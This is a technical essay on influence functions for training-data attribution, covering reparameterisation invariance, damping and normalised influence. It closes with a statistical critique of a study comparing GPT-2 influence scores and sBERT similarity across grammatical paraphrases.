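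The estimate is symmetric, but the effect of retraining usually isn't. In the earlier example, the model is the mean of 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10. Removing 10 has an estimated effect of −3 on the loss for 2, and removing 2 has the same estimated effect on the loss for 10. Recalculating the mean gives exact effects of −2.97 and −3.47.

In the same example, influence differs from the everyday idea of similarity. The value 4 scores 1 with itself but 3 with the value 2, whose gradient is longer. The value 5, whose gradient is zero, scores 0 even with itself. Neither result is possible with cosine similarity between nonzero embeddings, since each has a cosine of 1 with itself, the highest possible value.

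### Embeddings, plain gradients and shared words

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts gradient-based attribution methods with representation-based ones, which encode each text as a vector and assume that a training example close to the query probably influenced it. The vector can come from a separate text encoder, from the model's own hidden states (the activations inside the network) or from word counts. BM25, which Dai and colleagues use as a comparison, is a standard text-search score that depends only on the words two texts share. Scores from a separate encoder or from word counts are the same whichever model is under study, whereas an influence score can change whenever the model does.

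For hidden states the connection to influence is closer. In the notation used for EK-FAC, the gradient for one layer's weights at one token is $\delta a^\top$, with $a$ from the layer's input and $\delta$ from its output. The plain dot product of two such gradients factors:

$$\langle \delta_q a_q^\top,\; \delta_z a_z^\top \rangle = (\delta_q\cdot\delta_z)\,(a_q\cdot a_z).$$

Comparing hidden states gives only $a_q\cdot a_z$. The factor $\delta_q\cdot\delta_z$ compares the changes in the layer's output that would lower each loss. Two passages can produce nearly the same hidden state and still have almost no influence on each other if the model already predicts one of them with near certainty. If their next words differ, the influence can even be negative. For longer texts, the dot product sums these terms over all pairs of tokens, one from each text. The factored curvature behind EK-FAC keeps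 the two factors separate and weights each by its own inverse matrix.

An early experiment with images is consistent with this. In *Finding Influential Examples in Deep Learning Models*, Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén (2018) hoped that distance between embeddings could replace influence and take less computation. They trained a network on handwritten digits and studied two test images of a 6. For the image the network classified correctly, training images with nearby embeddings had high influence, and 6s had more influence than other digits. For the image it mistook for a 2, influence differed little between classes. Images far from the centre of their own class also had high influence. Two test images can't establish a general rule, but these are the cases where one would expect the size of the error to matter.

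Sun and colleagues measured how well several methods predict the results of retraining. They fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on many subsets of data and computed each method's linear datamodelling score, shown here multiplied by 100. LoGra is an influence method that compresses gradients, and TracIn here is the plain gradient dot product. TF-IDF compares texts by their words, giving rare words more weight, and GTE-Small is a text encoder.

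| Method | FLAN (language tasks) | SafeRLHF (safe and unsafe replies) | Average over four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra, largest version | 19.75 | 26.82 | 18.45 |
| TracIn | 14.75 | 10.60 | 11.33 |
| TF-IDF | 2.52 | 24.94 | 9.98 |
| GTE-Small | 0.92 | 26.80 | 7.65 |

The text encoder does as well as influence on SafeRLHF but predicts almost nothing on FLAN. Sun and colleagues then trained the same encoder to predict retraining results, and its average rose to 26.23, above LoGra, so comparing embeddings does not itself prevent good predictions. Their version also gives some training examples in a group more weight than others, which may explain part of the gain. Two vectors can be close because the texts have similar meanings or because training on one text affects the other, and an encoder trained to capture meaning may be poor at predicting the effects of training.

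### Normalised influence

An influence score is large if the training example's gradient is long, whatever the query. The top results for many different queries can therefore be the same few outliers or mislabelled examples. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) avoids this by finding the example that would affect the query most if no example could change the model by more than a fixed amount.

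Suppose the limit applies to the parameters. Changing an example's weight by $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by about $|\epsilon|\,\lVert H^{-1}g_z\rVert$. If this distance can't exceed some number $c$, the largest permitted weight change is $c/\lVert H^{-1}g_z\rVert$, and examples rank by the size of

$$\frac{s(q,z)}{\lVert H^{-1}g_z\rVert}.$$

Barshan and colleagues call this $\theta$-relative influence. They also define $\ell$-relative influence, which limits the expected squared change in the loss on outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. Here they replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix $F$, the average of $gg^\top$ over such outputs. To first order, the expected squared change is

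$$\epsilon^2\, g_z^\top F^{-1}\,F\,F^{-1} g_z = \epsilon^2\, g_z^\top F^{-1} g_z = \epsilon^2\, s(z,z),$$

so the score becomes $s(q,z)/\sqrt{s(z,z)}$. The denominator is the example's length in the inner product that $F^{-1}$ defines. Dividing by the query's length as well would give the cosine of the angle between the two gradients in that inner product. LoGra, as Sun and colleagues describe it, divides by both lengths, so every text scores 1 with itself and no score exceeds 1.

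Dividing by the length of the query's gradient doesn't change the ranking of training examples for a single query, but it matters when comparing queries. Without it, a sentence may score higher than its paraphrase with every training example simply because its gradient is longer.

Barshan and colleagues tested the effect on a CIFAR-10 image classifier by collecting the top five training images for each of 10,000 test images. Plain influence returned 4,869 different images, and the classifier gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. Relative influence returned 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.928. In a separate test on handwritten digits, they removed the top training image for each of 100 test images and retrained. Removing the images chosen by plain influence changed the parameters by 0.039 on average and the training loss by 0.879 (root mean square). Removing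 those chosen by relative influence changed both by about a tenth as much.

So normalising discards what someone looking for bad data wants to see. Once divided by its length, a score also no longer estimates how the loss would change if an example were removed. The plain score for a group of examples, or for a whole completion, is the sum of the scores for its parts, but normalised scores don't add up this way because each part has a different divisor. The five-number example has only one parameter, so normalising by both lengths leaves only the sign. Every score is 1 or −1, except the score for the perfectly fitted 5, which is zero divided by zero.

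Dai and colleagues nevertheless use the $\ell$-relative form in their work on grammar, to favour training sentences whose gradients align with the query's and to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating. This is reasonable for finding relevant sentences, but the estimated effect on the model can change after a rewording even if the normalised score doesn't.

### Invariance, equivariance and indifference

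Let $T$ be a transformation, such as a change of units or rewriting a sentence from active to passive. A measurement $m$ is invariant under $T$ if $m(Tx)=m(x)$ for every $x$. It is equivariant if its result changes in a known way, so that $m(Tx)=T'm(x)$ for some transformation $T'$ of the output. For example, when two heights are converted from metres to centimetres, their ratio is invariant because it stays the same, and their mean is equivariant because it is multiplied by 100.

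Indifference among variants is weaker than invariance. A measurement is indifferent between active and passive sentences if neither form tends to score higher. Scores within individual pairs can still differ a lot, as long as the differences roughly cancel across pairs. An experiment that finds no significant difference supports indifference at most, and with a small sample it may have missed a difference.

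Each of these properties is defined only relative to a specific transformation. A score based only on word counts is exactly invariant to word order, so it is the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", but it changes when a synonym replaces a word. *Predictive Hypothesis Identification* (2008) distinguishes rewriting a model's parameters from rewriting the observations. Choosing the parameters that make the data most probable is invariant to both, but choosing the most probable parameters after adding a prior (a probability distribution over parameters, set before seeing the data) is invariant only to rewriting the observations.

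*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) points out that the word "invariant" is slightly imprecise here. When the coordinates change, the best parameters should change too, so that they still describe the same function. With a prior, they can describe a different function, so the procedure is not equivariant.

### Linear changes of the parameters

Suppose someone describes the same model with new parameters $\varphi$, where $\theta = A\varphi$ and $A$ is an invertible matrix. The loss on example $z$ is now $\mathcal{L}(z,A\varphi)$. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to $\varphi$ is $A^\top g_z$, and the Hessian is $A^\top H A$. The new score is

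$$(A^\top g_q)^\top (A^\top H A)^{-1} (A^\top g_z) = g_q^\top A\,A^{-1} H^{-1} (A^\top)^{-1} A^\top g_z = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z .$$

Every $A$ cancels, so the score is invariant under any invertible linear change of the parameters. The proof assumes that $H$ is invertible and that no damping is added to it.

The estimated shift in the parameters, $-H^{-1}g_z$, is equivariant. In *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022) write the change of coordinates the other way round, as $\theta' = A\theta$, and show that the shift is multiplied by $A$, just like the parameters. They measure the difference $u$ between the estimated and true shifts as $\sqrt{u^\top H u}$ because this length, unlike Euclidean length, doesn't depend on the coordinates.

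This algebra matters in practice for neural networks. In many networks, a unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes no prediction. The two sets of parameters describe the same function, so it is reasonable to require that they get the same score. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) tests this requirement on PermPA, a measure that assigns a number of components to a model's activations. Across 1,500 contexts and five transformations that preserve the input–output function, PermPA's counts could change.

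A small example shows which scores are invariant. Let the Hessian $H$ be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and let the query's gradient be $(2,1)$. Training example P has the same gradient as the query, and training example Q has the gradient $(1,4)$. Let $A$ be diagonal with entries 10 and 1, so that it stretches the first coordinate of each gradient. The gradients of the query and P become $(20,1)$, Q's becomes $(10,4)$, and the Hessian's diagonal entries become 400 and 1.

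| Score with the query | P, before | P, after | Q, before | Q, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 5 | 401 | 6 | 204 |
| Ordinary cosine of the gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Influence, no damping | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Influence, damping 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| $\theta$-relative | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| $\ell$-relative | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

The plain dot product jumps from 5 to 401 for P, and its ranking of the two examples reverses. Influence stays at 2 because the larger gradient term is divided by a correspondingly larger curvature. It is $4/4+1/1$ before the change and $400/400+1/1$ afterwards. The $\theta$-relative score changes because its denominator is a Euclidean length. The $\ell$-relative score, computed here with $H$ standing in for $F$, doesn't change, but it ranks P above Q while plain influence ranks Q above P, so invariance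 to coordinates isn't enough to decide which score to use.

### Curved changes of coordinates

The new parameters need not be a linear function of the old ones. One could, for example, set $\theta = e^{\varphi}$ so that $\theta$ is always positive. Write $M$ for the matrix of first derivatives of $\theta$ with respect to $\varphi$. Gradients become $M^\top g$, as before, but the Hessian acquires an extra term:

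$$\nabla^2_\varphi J = M^\top H M + \sum_k \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_k}\,\nabla^2_\varphi\,\theta_k .$$

At an exact optimum every $\partial J/\partial\theta_k$ is zero, so the extra term vanishes and $M$ cancels just as $A$ did. If training stops early, the term remains and the score can change.

In the five-number example, the score of the number 10 for a query of 3 is −10 in either coordinate at the optimum, $\theta = 5$. Suppose instead that training stopped at $\theta = 4$. In the original coordinate, the gradients for 3 and 10 are 1 and −6, the Hessian is 1 and the score is −6. Under $\theta=e^\varphi$, both gradients become four times as large and the Hessian becomes $16 - 4 = 12$, so the score is $4\times(-24)/12 = -8$, although the model and its predictions are the same.

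Using the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian makes the undamped score independent of coordinates even when training is unfinished. This matrix involves no second derivatives of the model's outputs, so it becomes $M^\top G M$ with no extra term. In the example, it changes from 1 to 16 and the score remains −6. *Perturbation selection and influence measures in local influence analysis* (2008) relies on the same cancellation for an influence measure of the form $\nabla f^\top G^{-1}\nabla f$, where the coordinates describe a perturbation of a statistical model. There $G$ is a metric tensor, a matrix that gives the squared distance covered by a small step $u$ as approximately $u^\top G u$.

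### Damping, flat directions and compressed gradients

Damping prevents this cancellation in general. If $\theta = A\varphi$, the damped matrix $H+\lambda I$ should become $A^\top H A + \lambda A^\top A$, but applying the same damping in the new coordinates gives $A^\top H A + \lambda I$. The results agree in general only if $A^\top A = I$, that is, if $A$ merely rotates or reflects the parameters. Damping penalises Euclidean distance from the present parameters, and stretching one coordinate changes which models count as near. Since language models need damping, their influence scores depend to some degree on how their designers scaled the weights. In the table above the effect is modest, from 1.30 to 1.50, and P and Q keep their order, though this is not guaranteed in a large network.

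Without damping, the Hessian of a network with flat directions has no inverse. One can instead use a pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix in the curved directions and ignores the flat ones. In *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) work out which linear maps then preserve the score. They replace each gradient $g$ with $Pg$ and the curvature matrix $F$ with $PFP^\top$, where the matrix $P$ may also compress the gradients. $P$ preserves the score for every pair of gradients in the range of $F$ (the space that its curved directions span) if and only if it maps different vectors in that range to different vectors. An invertible change of parameters is the special case $P=A^\top$.

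A query's gradient may lie partly outside that range, since the loss on new text can vary in directions where the training loss is flat. The pseudoinverse removes the part outside the range in the original coordinates, but a linear change of coordinates can mix that part into the curved directions. Suppose $F$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0, the training gradient is $(1,0)$ and the query's gradient is $(1,1)$. The score is 1. If a change of coordinates adds each gradient's second entry to its first, the query's gradient becomes $(2,1)$, $F$ and the training gradient stay the same, and the score becomes 2. Hu and colleagues call this kind of error "leakage".

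Their result matters for methods that store short, randomly projected gradients. Researchers usually justify these methods by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which random projection roughly preserves the distances between vectors. Hu and colleagues object that influence instead depends on an inner product containing a matrix inverse, and projection changes the matrix being inverted. Preserving influence exactly requires storing at least as many numbers per gradient as $F$ has directions with nonzero curvature. In a network with more parameters than examples, this is typically about the number of training examples.

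Damping rules out exactness and weakens one invariance, but it makes another approximation practical by reducing the required length. That length depends on the effective dimension $\sum_j h_j/(h_j+\lambda)$, where $h_j$ are the eigenvalues of $F$. A direction adds nearly 1 to this sum when $h_j$ is far above $\lambda$, and nearly 0 when $h_j$ is far below it.

### Linear changes of the data's features

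In a linear model, a change of features works like a change of parameters. Suppose each input $x$ becomes $A^\top x$, for example because someone records lengths in different units or replaces two measurements with their sum and difference. The old prediction $x^\top\theta$ equals $(A^\top x)^\top\varphi$ with $\theta = A\varphi$. Refitting by least squares finds this $\varphi$, so every prediction stays the same and, by the proof above, so does every influence score. The model must be refitted because the old coefficients would give wrong predictions on the new features.

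Ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the sum of squared errors, does not have this property. Take two training points, $x=1$ with $y=2$ and $x=2$ with $y=4$, and a model $y=\theta x$. Least squares gives $\theta=2$ and predicts 6 at $x=3$. Ridge regression with $\lambda=1$ gives $\theta = 10/6$ and predicts 5. If the feature is measured in a unit one-tenth the size, so that its values are ten times as large, least squares still predicts 6 at the same point, but ridge regression now predicts 5.99. A smaller coefficient gives the same predictions in the new units, so the penalty has little effect on it. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* describes a more drastic case, in which writing each coefficient as $1/\theta$ removes the preference for small coefficients.

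A deep network can absorb a linear change of its inputs into the weights of its first layer, so it can still represent the same functions, though training may not find them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs can change the solution a network reaches when training stops early. Rotating the inputs does not change that solution on average if the initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction.

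### When more invariance makes a worse measure

Kornblith and colleagues compared the hidden activations of different networks. There, too, one might want a measure that is unchanged by every invertible linear map, since the next layer can undo such a map. They prove that when a layer has at least as many units as there are examples, such a measure gives the same score to every representation in which the examples' activations are linearly independent. This is because an invertible map can turn any $n$ linearly independent vectors into any other $n$. They prefer measures that are unchanged by rotations and overall scaling but still depend on which directions are large, since those directions tend to recur in networks trained from different starting points.

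Influence has a version of the same problem. One common stand-in for the Hessian, the empirical Fisher matrix, is the average of $g_ig_i^\top$ over the training examples. Stack the $N$ training gradients as the rows of a matrix $R$, so that $F=R^\top R/N$. If the gradients are linearly independent, the table of undamped scores between all pairs of training examples is

$$R\,F^{+}R^\top = N\,R\,(R^\top R)^{+}R^\top = N\,I,$$

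where $^+$ marks the pseudoinverse. Each training example scores $N$ with itself and 0 with every other, whatever the data are. If P and Q from the earlier table were the only two training examples, this matrix would give them a score of exactly 0 with each other, although their dot product is 6. Two near-identical sentences would get 0 as well, provided that their gradients were not exactly parallel.

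The score remains informative for a query outside the training set, because it then depends on how the query's gradient breaks down into training gradients. But the fully invariant score shows no similarity between different training examples. Damping restores some of that similarity, because the scores move towards plain dot products as $\lambda$ grows. A researcher who wants paraphrases to share credit may therefore be better off with a damped score, even though it depends slightly on the coordinates.

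### Rewording a sentence

These results do not cover paraphrases. A change of coordinates transforms every gradient and the Hessian together, so the matrices cancel. Rewording one sentence changes only its own gradient in the formula, from $g_x$ to $g_{x'}$. "The committee rejected the plan" and "The plan was rejected by the committee" differ in length and in the word the model must predict at each position, so their gradients are sums of different terms.

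Two sentences get equal influence scores if their log-probabilities differ by the same amount for all parameters near the trained ones, because their gradients are then identical. Relabelling the whole vocabulary consistently, in both the data and the model, has this effect. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee it for active and passive sentences, even if the trained model assigns both the same probability.

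For one particular query, the requirement is much weaker. The scores agree exactly when

$$g_q^\top H^{-1}(g_x - g_{x'}) = 0,$$

which means that the difference between the two gradients is perpendicular to the query's gradient in the inner product of the formula. Two sentences with very different gradients can satisfy this for one name and fail it for the next. If equality held for every possible query, the gradients themselves would have to be the same. A test with a few fixed queries can therefore find agreement between sentences that affect the model quite differently in other respects.

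## Sentence similarity under grammatical rewording

The influence formula doesn't guarantee that a sentence and its paraphrase will get similar scores, so this has to be tested by experiment. Liu and Penn (2025) did so in *Similarity, Transformation and the Newly Found Invariance of Influence Functions*, using 50 English sentences, each reworded in four ways. They wanted to know whether influence is "merely a direct consequence of semantic similarity". They thought the researchers who made the method practical had never considered this possibility. If influence does follow directly from similarity, comparing the meanings of sentences would give much the same answer as using gradients and curvature, with far less computation.

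Others had come close to the question. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) listed properties one would want when a model learns from a new example, including that influence decreases with semantic distance. The representation-based methods that Sun and colleagues describe assume that similar texts influence each other. Brinkman and Larsson Hörkén had compared influence with embedding distance for images in 2018. Liu and Penn add a controlled way of changing a sentence's form while keeping its basic meaning.

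### Four ways to reword a sentence

They asked ChatGPT for short factual statements like "Mozart composed symphonies", removed strange or duplicate ones, and kept 50. ChatGPT then rewrote each statement in four forms, and they checked the results by hand. Including the originals, there are 250 sentences.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Alexander conquered Persia. |
| Passive | Persia was conquered by Alexander. |
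| Cleft | It was Persia that Alexander conquered. |
| Topicalized | Persia, Alexander conquered. |
| VP-topicalized | Conquered Persia, Alexander did. |

The passive makes the object into the subject and changes the form of the verb. The cleft puts the object into a short clause beginning "It was". Topicalization moves the object to the front, and VP-topicalization moves the whole verb phrase (the verb with its object) and leaves "did" behind. All four keep who did what to whom, which is the sense of "meaning" that Liu and Penn adopt. But they change the emphasis, so "It was Persia that Alexander conquered" would be an odd answer to "What did Alexander do?"

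The 50 sentences are not very varied. Nearly all are about famous people, and several overlap. Two are about Fleming discovering penicillin, one with his first name and one without, and three are about Marie Curie. Most of these facts probably also appear in a language model's pretraining data. To reduce this problem, Liu and Penn made a second dataset that replaces the subjects with invented names, so that "Hillary climbed Everest" becomes "Zorvik climbed Everest".

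### The two measures

For sentence embeddings they used an sBERT model, Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, which turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers. The similarity score is the cosine between the original sentence's vector and the reworded sentence's vector. The model's developers trained it on more than a billion pairs of texts to pick out each text's true partner from a set of other texts. Some of the pairs were duplicate questions, which are close to paraphrases, but about three fifths of the available pairs came from Reddit comments. A high cosine therefore means that two texts belong together in a fairly broad sense.

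To compute influence, they used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They inserted the reworded sentences among the unrelated text of WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on the result. This meant they had to compute influence only over this small training set, not over all of GPT-2's pretraining data. They refer readers to Grosse and colleagues for details of the calculation.

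The query is the original sentence, and the training example is one of its rewordings. The score estimates how much a little extra weight on "Persia was conquered by Alexander" would raise the log-probability of "Alexander conquered Persia". The formula is symmetric, so swapping the two sentences gives the same score and only one direction needs to be computed. Liu and Penn padded the inserted sentences to 20 tokens to process sentences in batches.

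They don't report the damping, the learning rate or the number of passes over the data, all of which can affect influence scores. For comparison, *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state* documents a public model of the same kind, trained for three passes over 4,656 documents, or 1,746 steps, at a constant learning rate of 0.00003. The release includes the intermediate models.

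The missing details matter because the raw scores are huge, typically in the millions. With a training set of 4,656 examples, a score of 1.3 million would literally mean that removing one short sentence lowers the query's log-probability by about 280. A model that guessed at random among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a ten-token sentence a log-probability of about −108. Either the code leaves out a constant factor or the linear estimate is far outside the range where it works. The scores may still be good for comparing sentences, but they are not credible as predictions of what removing a sentence would do.

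Liu and Penn applied the arctangent to bring the scores into a manageable range. This function maps every number to a value between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ (about ±1.5708). It keeps the order but squeezes large numbers together: 1 becomes 0.785, 100 becomes 1.561 and one million becomes 1.570795. The smallest absolute similarity score in their main dataset is about 30,000, so the arctangent puts every score in that dataset within 0.00004 of $-\pi/2$ or $\pi/2$.

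### Friedman's test

A measure that depended only on who did what to whom would give all four rewordings of a sentence the same score. Real scores will always differ somewhat, so Liu and Penn tested whether some forms score consistently higher than others. The spread of the scores was too uneven for an ordinary analysis of variance, so they used Friedman's test, which uses only the ranks of the scores.

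For each sentence, one ranks the four rewordings from 1 (lowest score) to 4 (highest), and then adds up the ranks of each form over all the sentences. If the form made no difference, every form would have an average rank of about 2.5. With $n$ sentences, $k$ forms and rank sums $R_j$, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{12}{nk(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 \;-\; 3n(k+1).$$

It is zero when the rank sums are equal and grows as they differ more. With four forms, chance alone produces a value above 7.8 about 5% of the time.

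The published scores give rank sums for influence of 73 for the passive, 104 for the cleft, 152 for topicalization and 171 for VP-topicalization. Their squares add up to 68,490, so the statistic is $0.012 \times 68{,}490 - 750 = 71.88$, which matches the figure Liu and Penn report. The same calculation for sBERT gives 71.23, which also matches theirs. Both p-values are around $2 \times 10^{-15}$, so both measures vary with the form of the sentence.

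| Rewording | Influence, mean rank | Influence, median score | sBERT, mean rank | sBERT, median cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1.46 | 1.3 million | 3.74 | 0.937 |
| Cleft | 2.08 | 2.3 million | 2.46 | 0.908 |
| Topicalized | 3.04 | 3.2 million | 1.66 | 0.886 |
| VP-topicalized | 3.42 | 3.7 million | 2.14 | 0.899 |

The two measures have similar test statistics but rank the forms differently. The passive has the highest sBERT cosine for 39 of the 50 sentences and the lowest influence score for 32 of them. The two rankings are nearly opposite, though Liu and Penn call them exact opposites. Reversing sBERT's order would put plain topicalization first for influence, but VP-topicalization comes first.

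The statistic can't exceed $n(k-1)$, here 150, and dividing it by that maximum gives Kendall's $W$, which shows how well the sentences agree. $W$ is 1 if the forms come in the same order for every sentence and 0 if there is no common tendency. It is a little under 0.48 for both measures. The common tendency is real but far from uniform, and a researcher who picked a single sentence could easily find a different order. For 18 of the 50 sentences, some other form has a lower influence score than the passive, and for one of those the passive has the highest score of the four.

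### Why the passive comes last

Liu and Penn point out that the passive is the only one of the four rewordings that changes the verb's form or gives the original subject and object new grammatical roles. These differences could explain a low influence score, but the passive ranks first with sBERT despite them.

The difference may arise because GPT-2 learns to predict each word from the words before it. The cleft and the topicalized sentence keep the sequence "Alexander conquered", and the VP-topicalized sentence keeps "conquered Persia". The passive breaks up both, so training on it does less to improve the predictions needed for the original. sBERT processes the whole sentence at once, so it should depend less on such sequences.

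Gradient length, rather than similarity, could also explain the ranking. "Conquered Persia, Alexander did" is a rare kind of sentence, and a model usually has a longer gradient on text to which it assigns low probability. A long gradient increases the size of an example's influence scores for many queries, as explained in the previous section. The passive is the most ordinary of the four forms, so the ranking may partly reflect how unusual each form is. One could check this by dividing out the gradient's length or by measuring how much each rewording influences an unrelated sentence such as "Chopin composed nocturnes", but Liu and Penn report neither check.

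Familiarity with the facts is a less likely cause. With invented names, the statistic is still 65.57, the four forms rank in the same order, and the passive has the lowest score for 37 of the 50 sentences.

### The correlation of 0.93

Despite the opposed rankings, Liu and Penn report a "tight, linear correspondence" between the two measures, with a Pearson correlation of 0.9326 and a p-value of $2.62 \times 10^{-178}$. They present this figure on their poster under the words "Influence Captures Semantics".

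The p-value implies that the calculation used about 400 data points, because a correlation of this size gives a p-value near $10^{-178}$ with 400 points and about $10^{-89}$ with 200. The similarity task has 200 scores per measure (50 sentences in four forms), so the other 200 must come from the entity-invariance task, which compares a name's relation to the reworded sentence with its relation to the original.

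Pooling the tasks is a problem because their scores are different quantities. A similarity score is a plain cosine or influence score, whereas an entity score is the value for the reworded sentence minus the value for the original. In the full published results, 193 of the 200 influence scores for similarity are positive and 195 of the 200 for entities are negative, so the sign alone matches the task in 388 of 400 cases. The arctangent leaves little besides the sign, and replacing every influence score with +1 or −1 still gives a correlation of 0.9326.

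The sBERT scores separate the tasks just as clearly. The cosines in the similarity task all lie between 0.73 and 0.97, while the median differences in the entity task lie between −0.09 and −0.05. So the correlation mainly reflects which task each score came from. It also depends on the arbitrary order of subtraction in the entity scores. If they were calculated as the original minus the rewording, almost all the influence scores would be positive in both tasks, and the correlation would be close to zero.

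The effect can be strong enough to reverse a correlation. Suppose one group contains the points (9, 11), (10, 10) and (11, 9), and another contains (−11, −9), (−10, −10) and (−9, −11). The correlation is −1 within each group but 0.99 over all six points. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue that such reversals are more common than researchers think and usually lead to wrong interpretations.

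### Correlation within the task

Calculating the correlation separately for each task removes the gap between them. On the arctangent scores, the correlation is about −0.12 for similarity and −0.10 for entities. These figures aren't very informative either, because they depend mostly on the few scores with an unusual sign.

An ordinary Pearson correlation treats every point as independent, but here each sentence supplies four points per task. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, discuss this problem for experiments that measure the same people several times. Their alternative fits one line per person, all with the same slope. Applied to sentences, it would show whether, among rewordings of the same original, those with higher influence scores also tend to have higher cosines.

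Ranks give a simple version of this check that the arctangent can't distort. For each sentence, the influence ranks of the four rewordings can be correlated with their sBERT ranks. The correlation averages −0.42 over the 50 sentences, and is negative for 39 of them, zero for 5 and positive for 6. Nearly all of this comes from the general preferences in the table above, since the mean ranks alone would produce −0.41. Once those preferences are accounted for, an unusually high cosine for a particular rewording is almost no help in predicting its influence.

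This weakens one of the paper's arguments. Liu and Penn say their main limitation is that the two measures come from different kinds of model, since GPT-2 uses only earlier words and sBERT uses the whole sentence. They are somewhat reassured by the correlation, which they take as a sign that this difference wasn't enough to make the scores diverge. But the scores do diverge within the similarity task, and the experiment doesn't show whether the measure or the model is responsible.

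The negative result is also limited because every pair in the similarity task is a sentence and its own paraphrase. As Bakdash and Marusich note, a narrow range in either measure can make a correlation small. Influence and sBERT might both separate paraphrases from unrelated sentences well but rank the paraphrases differently. Testing this would require unrelated and loosely related pairs, which the experiment doesn't include.

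## Entity invariance as a test of meaning

In the similarity task, influence scores depended on grammatical form about as strongly as sBERT's cosines did. The "invariance" in the title of Liu and Penn's paper comes from a second task, which they call entity invariance and which relates a sentence to a name instead of to another sentence. They argue that a model should relate "Alexander" to "Alexander conquered Persia" in the same way that it relates "Alexander" to "Persia was conquered by Alexander", because Alexander does the same thing in both.

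### The task and its results

The entity is always the subject of the original sentence. Write $e$ for the entity, $b$ for the original sentence and $t$ for one of its rewordings. The two scores are

$$\text{sBERT: } \cos(e,t)-\cos(e,b), \qquad \text{influence: } s(e,t)-s(e,b).$$

A score of zero means the name has the same relation to the rewording as to the original. A negative score means the relation has weakened. Liu and Penn used the same 50 sentences and four rewordings as before, and again applied Friedman's test. They also repeated the influence calculation with made-up names. The mean ranks and Kendall's $W$ below come from their published scores, and the highest rank is 4.

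| | sBERT | Influence | Influence, made-up names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, mean rank | 2.78 | 2.48 | 3.02 |
| Cleft, mean rank | 1.72 | 2.50 | 2.22 |
| Topicalized, mean rank | 3.12 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| VP-topicalized, mean rank | 2.38 | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Friedman's $\chi^2$ | 32.57 | 0.17 | 11.71 |
| p-value | 0.0000004 | 0.983 | 0.008 |
| Liu and Penn's effect size | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Kendall's $W$ | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0.08 |

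With sBERT, the cleft weakens the link to the name most. Liu and Penn write that the passive preserves it best, but topicalization does slightly better in their data, with a higher mean rank and a median drop of 0.053, compared with 0.054 for the passive. With influence, the four forms differ little for real names. They differ more for made-up names, where the passive has the highest mean rank, although it had the lowest mean rank for influence in the similarity task.

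Liu and Penn's effect size is $\sqrt{\chi^2/n}$. They count anything above 0.5 as large and describe the 0.48 for made-up names as moderate, "almost large". With four forms the effect size can reach $\sqrt3$, about 1.73, so 0.48 is weaker than "almost large" suggests. Kendall's $W$, which can't exceed 1, is only 0.08 for the same data. This means the rankings of the four forms in two randomly chosen sentences have an average rank correlation of about 0.06. Even for sBERT the average is only 0.20.

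### From invariance to meaning

Liu and Penn conclude that there is evidence that influence functions "point towards a deeper encoding of semantics". Their argument has three premises:

1. A representation of meaning should not change when someone rewords a sentence without changing what it means.
2. The passive, the cleft and the two kinds of topicalization keep the meaning.
3. Influence scores relative to a fixed name show no difference among these rewordings, whereas sBERT's scores do.

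The resilience appears only in this task, which they say arguably measures "differences in differences in meaning", and they don't claim that influence functions are a better alternative to sBERT. But they think the result brings researchers closer to working with the meaning of sentences instead of their phrasing, and they know of no vector-based representation that shows the same resilience.

### Passing the test without tracking meaning

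Liu and Penn argue, by analogy with computer vision, that a representation of meaning should be invariant. Vision researchers test whether a system still recognises a shape that has been moved or rotated. Liu and Penn also give a practical reason, based on Shi and Penn's earlier finding that the surrounding document can obscure an inserted passage when a language model has to answer questions about it. If the link between an answer and its sentence depends on the answer's position, rewording the passage could change this effect. Matelsky and colleagues also include "noise invariance" among the properties they want influence to have, and rewording is a kind of noise if only the meaning should matter.

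The requirement is reasonable, but a measure can meet it without tracking meaning. A score based only on whether a sentence contains "Alexander" would be the same for the original and all four rewordings, but also for "Persia conquered Alexander", which reverses the event. A useful measure must also change when the meaning changes, and Liu and Penn do not test for this.

Random scores would also pass, with a non-significant result 95% of the time, because Friedman's test detects differences between forms that are consistent across sentences, and random scores have none. The real scores aren't random, but they vary a lot within sentences. For one of the 50 sentences, influence falls by 12.6 million relative to the original in the passive and by 39.6 million under VP-topicalization. Such differences can cancel across sentences, so the result supports the claim that no form consistently scores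 higher than the others, but not that a sentence's influence stays the same when its form changes.

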